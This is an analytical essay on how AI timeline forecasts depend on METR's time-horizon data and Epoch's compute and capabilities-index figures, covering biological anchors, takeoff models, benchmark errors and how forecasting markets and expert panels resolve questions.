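Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy developed the idea into a detailed model. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the compute needed to train it as:

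training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs per second of human-speed thought. Cotra put it at around 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training examples an AI of this size needs. H is how many seconds of such thought it takes before the AI can learn whether it did well. (Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, which is unrelated to METR's time horizons.) She considered anything from one second to several years plausible for H. A year has about 30 million seconds, so her median requirements ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

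These were three of Cotra's six "biological anchors", for short, medium and long values of H. The others, which Epoch AI also summarises, included the computing a human brain does by age 32 and all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution. She weighted the six and combined them into one distribution, then projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would rise, which gave a median of 2050.

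Cotra's combined distribution covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, she spent most of her time on this distribution and relatively little on the three growth rates, which turned out to matter a great deal.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model in 2023. His Full Takeoff Model keeps a brain-based estimate of the compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive work, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He assumed that training AI to do 20% of this work takes 10,000 times less compute. As AI advances from 20% to all of this work in the model, it takes over a growing share of research on chips and software, which speeds up further progress. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040.

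Epoch's dataset influenced Davidson's report but not Cotra's, which was written before Epoch was founded in 2021. Davidson cited Epoch's estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress. Epoch also programmed his model and ran its simulations, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains.

Epoch's own Direct Approach, also from 2023, estimates how much compute a language model would need to write scientific papers that people can't distinguish from human ones, without using the brain as a reference. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the method as a game in which a judge reads a text token by token until they are 90% sure whether a human or an AI wrote it. If each token shifts the odds by an average of 0.1%, an ideal judge who starts at even odds reaches 9 to 1 after about 2,200 tokens. Real judges use the evidence less well. If they need ten times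 as much text, the AI can fool them for 22,000 tokens, which is longer than a typical paper.

A scaling law links this number to compute. DeepMind researchers derived the law by training more than 400 language models and measuring how prediction errors fall as models and training data grow. Epoch extrapolated it to estimate how much compute an AI would need to fool a human judge for long enough. It treated this amount as an upper limit, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. Combining the estimate with Epoch's projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms gave a median of 2033.

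The threshold again depends on judgement. Nobody had measured how far human judges fall short of an ideal judge, and Convergence Analysis found the forecast date fairly sensitive to that gap and to the required length of text. Epoch later found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data, and correcting the scaling law moved the forecast date earlier.

Epoch's later model, GATE, returns to using the brain to estimate how much compute AGI requires. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both use Cotra's method to set this requirement. GATE also simulates how automation affects the wider economy and how the extra output pays for more AI.

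| Model | Requirement | Growth inputs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Six comparisons with biology | Cotra's own projections | 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Brain-based, following Cotra | Davidson's equations, informed partly by Epoch's estimates | 2040 |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Scientific text that people can't tell from human work | Epoch's projections | 2033 |
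| GATE | Brain-based, following Cotra | Epoch's model of investment and research | 2034 |

The two models forecast somewhat different milestones, so their medians, 2033 and 2034, aren't strictly comparable. Still, the dates look close for models with quite different thresholds, which is some evidence that the choice of threshold doesn't determine the date by itself. This agreement is little evidence about the growth rates, because the same organisation built both models.

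If the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs, three of the four forecasts are wrong for the same reason. The size of the error depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the forecasters thought, the milestone comes 6.3 years later with threefold annual growth, but only 2.6 years later with 15-fold growth. Faster progress has therefore made the compute requirement, Cotra's most uncertain number, less important to the forecast date.

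### What happened when the inputs changed

Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at her model using an analysis by the critic Crox. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, based on Epoch's numbers for 2020–25, which neither had when they made their forecasts, and its projections for later years.

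The AI Futures Project reports that the Full Takeoff Model's median date moves from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s when the model is updated for actual growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. This brings it close to the dates from the Direct Approach and GATE. The three models now depend more on the same recent trends, so their closer agreement is not independent confirmation.

A rough calculation shows how the forecast date can change so much. In mid-2025 the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since mid-2020, a 243-fold improvement, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is about eight million times that. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches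 the requirement in 5.9 years, around mid-2031. This leaves out AI's help with research, which would bring the date forward, and any slowdown in investment, which would delay it.

Errors in Epoch's compute figures have a fairly small effect on this date. When Epoch infers compute from test scores, its typical error is a factor of 2.2. If its estimate for the largest run is too high by that much, the date moves about three and a half months later. A tenfold overestimate would move it ten months later. Epoch's interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold. Replacing fivefold growth with fourfold puts the date in late 2031, and replacing it with sixfold puts the date at the end of 2030.

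AI 2027 also depended on a projection of computing power. The scenario's compute supplement projected that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year, and that a leading company's would grow about 3.4-fold a year. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than that in 2025, roughly quadrupling by Epoch's estimate. The AI Futures Project nevertheless projected slower growth for the leading developer in its December 2025 model, which is one reason that model gave later dates.

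### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress, the other part of effective compute, is much harder to measure because nobody can count it the way Epoch counts operations. Researchers instead compare models from different years and estimate how much less compute the newer ones needed for the same performance. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. In the note for METR that presents his simpler model, Kwa says the two key uncertainties behind AI timelines are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the automation of real work.

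The table below repeats the calculation for Davidson's requirement with different rates of algorithmic progress, keeping the growth of training compute at fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Origin | Growth of effective compute in three years | Reaches 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | Cotra's assumption for her short-horizon anchor | 250-fold | Mid-2036 |
| 2.5-fold | Epoch's study of image recognition, used in the Direct Approach | 2,000-fold | Early 2032 |
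| 3-fold | Epoch's estimate for language models | 3,400-fold | Mid-2031 |
| 5-fold | Kwa's assumption | 16,000-fold | Second half of 2029 |
| 60-fold | Top of the published range | 27 million-fold | Autumn 2025 |

Over three years, the threefold and sixtyfold rates differ by a factor of 8,000. A sixtyfold rate since 2020 is incompatible with Davidson's requirement, because the date they imply together has passed without AI that can do all cognitive work. The rate might be right for a few recent years, or the requirement might be far too low, but a forecaster can't simply put the highest growth estimate into the old model.

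Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Models may improve much faster at solving mathematics problems than at predicting the next word of ordinary text. Such differences can be large. Epoch's figures show that the price of using AI to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Developers can also train a small model on text written by a larger one, which makes the small model look extremely efficient unless the researcher counts some of the compute that went into the larger one.

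Epoch's data affects more of these estimates than the two in the rows with its name. Comparing the efficiency of two models requires knowing how much compute each one took, and for closed models there are few other sources. If Epoch inferred one of the figures from test scores, the comparison partly measures Epoch's assumption about efficiency, and an independent analysis of the same entries would have the same problem.

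An error in estimating algorithmic progress affects some forecasts much more than others. Davidson bases his compute requirement on the brain, so a faster growth rate leaves the requirement unchanged and brings the date forward. The AI Futures Model sets its requirement by comparing past time horizons with past effective compute. Suppose the milestone is 12 doublings of the time horizon away, and the horizon has been doubling twice a year. If effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year, the milestone needs 15⁶ (about 11 million) times today's effective compute. If it has really been growing 300-fold a year, the milestone needs 300⁶ times today's level. Either way it takes six years, because the forecaster has used the same growth rate to set the requirement and to predict when AI will meet it.

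The two errors stop cancelling out when one of the trends changes. If the growth of training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the six-year forecast lengthens to about eight years if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but to less than seven if it is sixtyfold. The real difference might be smaller, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a slowdown in chip supply could also slow algorithmic progress.

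### Are compute and time horizons independent evidence?

GATE's date would stay the same even if METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks. An overestimate of GPT-4's compute by Epoch would likewise leave METR's chart unchanged. A compute-based forecast that agrees with a horizon-based one is therefore a better check on METR's measurements than another forecast made from METR's chart.

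The two kinds of forecast are less independent in what they assume about the future. Models like Davidson's explicitly assume that AI will become capable enough once effective compute passes some level. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't include compute as a variable, but the time horizons on it rose while developers were rapidly expanding their computing power and improving their algorithms. Extending the line assumes that whatever drove the rise will continue. If chips, money or good training data run short in 2027, both kinds of forecast will probably be too early.

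Suppose this common assumption typically causes a two-year error in each date, and each forecast's own data and judgements typically cause a separate two-year error. The correlation between the forecasts' errors is then 0.5, and the two forecasts count as about 1.3 independent ones. If the common error were three years, they would count as about 1.2. The AI Futures Model couldn't serve as an independent third forecast, because it combines METR's time horizons with projections of effective compute.

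Forecasters can't easily use past data to test the common assumption either. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though it probably took less compute to train. A forecaster who assumes a close link between compute and capability can attribute the improvement to better algorithms and conclude that GPT-5 had more effective compute. Forecasters can give the same explanation whenever a model does better than its training compute would suggest. To test the link properly, they would have to estimate a new model's algorithmic efficiency before seeing its scores.

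## The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second measure of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI progress by combining benchmark scores, without estimating how long tasks take people, so it could be a valuable check on METR's chart. But forecasters also use the index to fill gaps in that chart, and when they do, it no longer works as a check.

### How the index is built

To compare models that took different tests, Epoch borrows a method that educators developed for students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

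expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

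Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 80%. B also scores 50% on a newer test that A never took. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is about 14 points more capable than A, and the new test is about 14 points harder than the old one. A's expected score on the new test is then 20%. Chains of overlapping results like these let Epoch compare models that have no tests in common.

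Since the units are arbitrary, Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models came out 13 and a half months apart, so the index rose by about 18 points a year between them by definition. The index can only show whether progress at other times was faster or slower than that. However, the calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so the index's steady rise is an empirical finding.

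*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) calculated the original version of the index from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, none of them METR's. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including "METR Time Horizons" (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*), so it is no longer completely separate from METR's measure. METR's results probably have little effect on most scores, but they could matter more for a model with few other results, since Epoch needs only four informative scores to include a model.

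### How scores change when Epoch re-estimates them

New results can change the scores of old models because Epoch estimates all the scores together. The table compares scores from an Epoch analysis of models released up to December 2025 with those Epoch used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Earlier score | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
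| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 | 146.4 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier table and slightly behind it in the later one. The index is therefore too imprecise to show which of two similar models is better. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Some much weaker models' scores changed more, including that of LLaMA-7B, from early 2023, which gained 4.5 points.

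The growth rate has been more stable. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. The two analyses divide the models differently, so the difference between 14 and 15 doesn't indicate a slowdown.

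### How closely the index follows METR's time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested how well their capability scores predicted METR's time horizons, using the roughly 26 models that had both. They fitted a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of these models, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning the line accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

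The combined score did better than most individual benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results. SWE-bench Verified tests software skills, as METR does, but its R² was negative, so its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

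The 0.85 correlation is good evidence that METR's chart isn't just a product of METR's choice of tasks. If it were, a score built from 38 other benchmarks should not have predicted the horizons so well. But newer models tend to have both higher capability scores and longer horizons, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Even a model's release date would predict its horizon to some extent.

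Comparing models of similar age is a harder test. Claude Opus 4 and o3 came out about a month apart in 2025, and the September scores put o3 four points higher. Epoch's rule of thumb is that the horizon doubles with every five points, so o3's should be about 1.75 times as long. METR measured 121 minutes for o3 and 101 for Opus 4, a ratio of 1.2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical ECI scores, but METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 is 50% longer. METR's ranges are wide enough that chance could explain both differences. Another possible explanation is that Claude models are unusually good at coding for their general ability, a pattern Ho and colleagues also found in their benchmark data.

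Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI increased by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizons by 40% that October, and called the results consistent. If five ECI points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, the two increases should have been the same size. The ECI's growth of 8 points a year before the change would imply a doubling time of 7.5 months, and its growth of 15 points a year afterward would imply four months. A 40% increase in growth would have shortened the doubling time only to about 5.4 months. Either the relation between the measures changed, or the estimates are too noisy to show that it stayed the same.

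Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration, by a factor of 1.95, but their method isn't very reliable at detecting one. When they tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

The measures could also agree because both concentrate on the same kind of task. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Epoch notes that these three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning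 models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Both explanations could be true, since AI may have become more capable in general while improving fastest on tasks that a program can grade. The ECI now includes some less clear-cut tests, such as one of creative writing, but it can't show how fast AI is improving at work that nobody has turned into a benchmark. Adding the ECI to METR's chart protects against errors in METR's tasks and human timings, but does little about a bias towards tasks that are easy to grade.

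### Converting points into time horizons

When METR hasn't tested a new model, forecasters can estimate its time horizon from its ECI score. When it launched the index, Epoch AI noted that five points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same rule for the 80% horizon. By this rule, the horizon doubles every four months if scores rise 15 points a year, and every 4.3 months if they rise 14.

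Ho and colleagues' original formula gives a similar answer:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is on the paper's own scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188. The best models gained 0.55 in C per year, which is 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives about five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four. The two models differ by 0.84 in C and by 20 points on the ECI, so one doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points.

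These results can't confirm METR's four-month doubling time, because the number of points per doubling comes from METR's data. Suppose the true doubling time was six months, and METR found four because it overestimated the lengths of its longer tasks. The ECI would still rise by 15 points a year, and fitting it to METR's horizons would still give five points per doubling, and so a doubling time of four months. With the correct task lengths, the fit would give 7.5 points per doubling, and the same growth in the ECI would imply a doubling time of six months.

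METR's change of tasks in January 2026 had this kind of effect. GPT-5 scores 23.8 points higher on the ECI than the March 2023 version of GPT-4. METR measured both models' 50% horizons on its old and new task suites, so we can calculate the conversion between ECI points and horizons for each suite.

| METR's tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doublings | ECI points per doubling | Doubling time at 15 points a year |
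|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 5.4 min | 138 min | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 months |
| Version 1.1 | 3.5 min | 214 min | 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 months |

The same two models and the same growth in the ECI give a doubling time of either 4.1 or 3.2 months, depending on which version of METR's tasks is used for the conversion. A line through only two models gives a crude estimate, but the difference shows that the rule of five points is specific to the data available when Epoch launched the index. Forecasters who still use the rule with version 1.1 horizons may be combining two inconsistent sets of measurements.

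The ECI can provide separate evidence about changes in the pace of progress. The best scores continued to rise at about 14 points a year up to June 2026, which supports extending METR's trend of a time horizon that doubles every four months to that date. A rise of only seven points in the year after METR's last measurements would have been a reason to doubt that the trend had continued. The ECI scores don't test the number of hours METR assigned to each task.

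### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, and has published it in the documents accompanying its models since Claude Mythos Preview. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, explains that Anthropic uses Epoch's method but adds results from its internal benchmarks. Outsiders can't check those benchmarks. Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, so the consultant had to read the values off it before converting them into time horizons.

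In November 2026 Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used the AECI for a similar estimate. According to Naam, Todd's chart suggests that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The hours come from a conversion based on METR's data, not from a measurement by Anthropic.

Errors in METR's data therefore affect the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, so a model eight points above it would have a horizon of 36 hours if the horizon doubles every five points, or 48 hours if it doubles every four. Starting instead from Barry's noise-corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6 gives 23 hours at five points per doubling. Todd may have used a different conversion, but any conversion from index points to hours requires data on task lengths.

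Todd's estimate agrees well with the horizon of about a working week reported from METR's longer tasks on 20 November. Naam seems to have written his post the same day, after the chart had appeared, so Todd probably made the estimate without those results. If so, the estimate was a successful prediction and suggests that the relation between index points and METR's horizons still holds beyond the old tasks. But it should not count as a second measurement of the week-long horizon, because both figures depend on METR's way of timing tasks.

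The AI Futures Project used the AECI's long-term trend to adjust its estimate of how fast coding uplift is growing, and METR used the AECI in its November assessment of Anthropic. A mistake in Anthropic's internal benchmarks could therefore affect both of these analyses as well as the AECI itself.

### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Errors in the tests that the ECI combines also affect its scores. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems (43% in the first three tiers of difficulty and 40% in the fourth). Epoch now uses a model's score on the corrected version if there is one. Otherwise, it rescales the old score, assuming that no model could have got the faulty problems right.

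This kind of error makes strong models look more alike than they are. Suppose two models score 20% and 40% on a benchmark where 43% of the problems are faulty. Dividing by the highest possible score, 57%, gives corrected scores of 35% and 70%. If the slope is 0.1, the gap between the models is 9.8 ECI points with the original scores and 14.7 with the corrected ones. In practice the effect on the index is much smaller, because both models also have scores on other benchmarks and Epoch re-estimates the faulty benchmark's slope and difficulty at the same time.

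Epoch doesn't say how far the FrontierMath correction moved the index, but comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough idea. The September scores should include the correction, and they also reflect all the other new data. Among models that led the earlier index when they came out, none moved by more than about 1.2 points between the two sets, or roughly one month of progress. Other changes could have canceled out a larger effect, or fixing GPT-5 at 150 could have hidden one, but there is no sign that the correction substantially changed the trend.

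SWE-bench Verified has different flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so the net effect is unclear.

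Epoch rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026, but still lists it among the index's 59 benchmarks and gives no error rate for it there. Its flaws may therefore still affect the index, but nobody has published by how much. They could also have affected AI 2027's forecast and its later grading, since both used the benchmark.

Ho and colleagues' tests suggest that one bad benchmark is unlikely to change the trend much. They recalculated the growth rate 100 times, each time after randomly removing several benchmarks. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. That range is about 10 to 15 ECI points a year, which at 4.5 points per doubling means doubling times of about 5.2 to 3.5 months.

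They also compared scores on benchmarks that AI companies report with scores on those the companies don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test therefore gave no clear evidence that companies had trained for particular benchmarks or selected flattering results. But it couldn't detect a bias that affects both groups, such as a shortage of tasks that are hard to grade.

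Errors in the index can also spread to forecasts based on compute. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores and Epoch's compute data to estimate algorithmic progress. They measured how much capability rises with compute within three families of Llama models, whose members differ mainly in compute, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms. Their central estimate was a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, with a plausible range from no reduction to fiftyfold. A forecaster who uses the sixfold figure in a compute model relies on Epoch's benchmark data as well as its compute data.

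## Forecasting platforms, expert panels and official reports

Forecasters and survey respondents can depend on METR and Epoch without putting any data into a model. A question writer may name one of the two organisations as the resolution source, which makes whatever it publishes the correct answer. The writer may also quote its latest figure as background.

The effect of an error in METR's data depends on how a forecasting question uses the data. Suppose METR overestimates every time horizon by 50%. If forecasters use METR's figures only as background and another source resolves the question, their forecasts will tend to be too high, and the error will become visible when the question resolves. If METR's figures resolve the question, the mistaken figure counts as correct, and a forecaster who judged AI's real ability perfectly will score badly. If METR's figures serve both purposes, the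 error raises both the starting value and the final value, so forecasters can score well for years without anybody noticing that the time horizons are wrong.

### Questions that METR or Epoch settles

The research organisation RAND runs a forecasting platform with a question about training compute. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and counts only models released before June 2027. To decide whether a model meets the threshold, the administrators use the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise wait for Epoch's estimate. If Epoch has stopped making estimates, they will consult experts or other research organisations.

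Epoch's confidence ratings "will not affect resolution", so a "Speculative" entry counts as much as a "Confident" one. Epoch is 90% confident that its speculative figures are within a factor of about 31 of the true values. A speculative entry of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP would resolve the question as Yes, even though the developer could plausibly have used as little as 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The administrators will void the question if they learn that a model published before it opened in September 2025 had already reached the threshold. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which was published in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so doubling that one entry would be enough to void the question.

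Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, has a market on METR's trend itself, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* In March 2026, bettors gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below 4.5 months. The market will be settled using a line fitted to the models that set new records. One user calculated that if METR published no more measurements after Claude Opus 4.6, the market could still be settled at 3.7 months, based on the seven record-setting models of the preceding year.

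A change of tasks is harder to deal with. If METR publishes a new suite, the market uses it only if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. METR's tasks of November 2026 are longer and more open-ended than the old ones, so somebody has to decide whether they qualify. That decision could easily change which answer wins. The market divides the possible answers into half-month ranges, and METR's change of tasks in January lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, a drop of two ranges. The market's criteria also have no rule for measurements that METR calls unreliable, such as those above 16 hours.

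Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has the final say on how the market resolves. The market uses a question from a survey that his group designed with AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Lifland also decided the outcomes of the previous year's survey, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that he kept his own entry off the public leaderboard for that reason. The precaution was sensible, but his overlapping roles show how small the field is, since he both builds forecasts on METR's data and decides which METR data count when others' forecasts are scored.

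Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* comes from the same survey. In April, bettors gave a 73% chance to a score of at least 170. If Epoch changes its method or its set of benchmarks, the resolver will use the latest official scores. If the scores come to mean something different, he may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. The index combined 37 benchmarks when these terms were written and now covers 59. Re-estimation has already moved some leading models' scores by about a point, so a model near 170 could end the year on either side of it with no change in capability.

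Some forecasting questions are resolved by the answers to others. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* resolves the same way as a Metaculus question, which relies on METR's figures. The answer is Yes if METR credits any model with an 80% horizon of at least three hours before the end of the year. Manifold's bettors put the chance at 86% in April. Forecasters on both sites were predicting the same number on METR's website, so similar odds on the two sites would not be independent confirmation.

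On 8 May METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which meets the condition by six minutes. According to Barry's analysis, fitting another reasonable curve could as much as double a recent model's 80% horizon, so a six-minute margin is far too small to show what AI could really do. The terms don't require the margin to show that, and on a literal reading, a later correction to 2 hours 50 minutes would not change the answer, because METR would still have made the higher estimate during 2026.

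METR could also have stopped producing a comparable number. A bettor in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* quoted an informal poll of METR's staff about the end of 2026. The staff thought METR was only about 60% likely to still be reporting something like its current measure, because it had too few long tasks. If it was, they gave on average a 68% chance to a 50% horizon above 16 hours and a 29% chance to one above 32 hours. METR did extend its task suite, and the reported horizon of about a working week is longer than most of them expected.

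Platforms sometimes annul a question, which leaves forecasts on the record that can never be scored. romeodean (2024) asked Metaculus users *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?*, and the site annulled the question on 1 January 2025. Later that month, Metaculus (2024) annulled another question, about a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, to which its users had given a 90% chance.

A resolution source can be incomplete as well as wrong. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked for the best score on METR's research benchmark, RE-Bench. The median forecast was 1.1, close to the official answer of 1.13. That score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them.

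### How a baseline draws answers together

Many surveys include the present value of whatever they ask about. A respondent can then estimate how much the quantity will grow and multiply.

Suppose three people expect the best time horizon to grow by a factor of 1.5, 2 and 3 by the end of the year. If the questionnaire gives the present value as 1.5 hours, they answer 2.25, 3 and 4.5 hours, and the highest answer is twice the lowest. Without a baseline, they might guess present values of 45 minutes, 1.5 hours and 3 hours and answer about 1.1, 3 and 9 hours, so the highest would be eight times the lowest. The baseline removes most of the disagreement without changing what anybody thinks about the speed of progress. Any error in it also affects all three answers. If the true present value is 20% lower, each answer is 25% higher than it would have been with the correct baseline.

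This happened to some extent in the 2025 AI Digest survey, which 421 people answered. The questionnaire gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI figure was from August 2024, not December. With hindsight, the starting value should have been about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the corrected starting value would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old baseline accounts for a small part of the error. Most of it came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

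Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and came third in that survey, made the same mistake. She first thought she had misread the revenue question, but then realised, as she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that she must have multiplied the survey's baseline by the growth she thought appropriate. Her forecast was about $17 billion, or 3.8 times the $4.5 billion she remembered. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives $24 billion, which would have removed about half of her error.

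Respondents do not always stay close to the baseline. The survey at first gave the best SWE-bench Verified score as 55%, although OpenAI soon announced 71.7%, and some respondents reasoned from the old number. That should have made forecasts too low, but the median forecast was 88%, higher than the actual best score of 80.9% at the end of 2025.

Forecasters also see METR's and Epoch's figures outside the questionnaire. AISI's 4.2-month doubling time, for example, came from METR's data. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an international group of experts, and Stanford University's AI Index 2026 also include figures from METR and Epoch. A panellist who reads official reports instead of METR's website may therefore see the same measurements and think that several institutions have confirmed them.

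Older surveys don't have this problem. In December 2024, three months before METR published its chart, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field. The chart can't have influenced their answers, although some respondents may already have seen Epoch's compute data. Asking similar people the same questions again would be one of the better ways to find out how much METR's chart has changed researchers' minds.

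### The panel of April and May 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel includes experts (AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists) and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the experts, the superforecasters and members of the public how long METR's best 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours.

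The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 1.5 hours as the baseline when the survey began. An earlier report from the institute lists background material and historical baselines with each question, so panellists probably saw this figure before answering. The table adds the doubling time that each group's answer implies, counting from 20 April.

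| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The three medians for the end of 2026 are within half an hour of each other, although the groups know very different amounts about AI. A common baseline can't fully explain this agreement, because the answers also required a growth rate, and the implied rates are similar too. They are close to the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper and much slower than the four-month doubling time that several forecasters were using by then. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

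The agreement disappears when the same people forecast slightly further ahead. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 more doublings, roughly as many as the experts expected in the rest of 2026. At an unchanged pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, but the experts' median forecast is 2030. The public expected the last 1.4 doublings to take more than a decade. The baseline seems to have anchored the groups' estimates of AI's level at the time, but not their forecasts of later progress.

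On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published the horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only about 20 minutes below the experts'. The panel had underestimated benchmark results before. In the November and December 2025 wave, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

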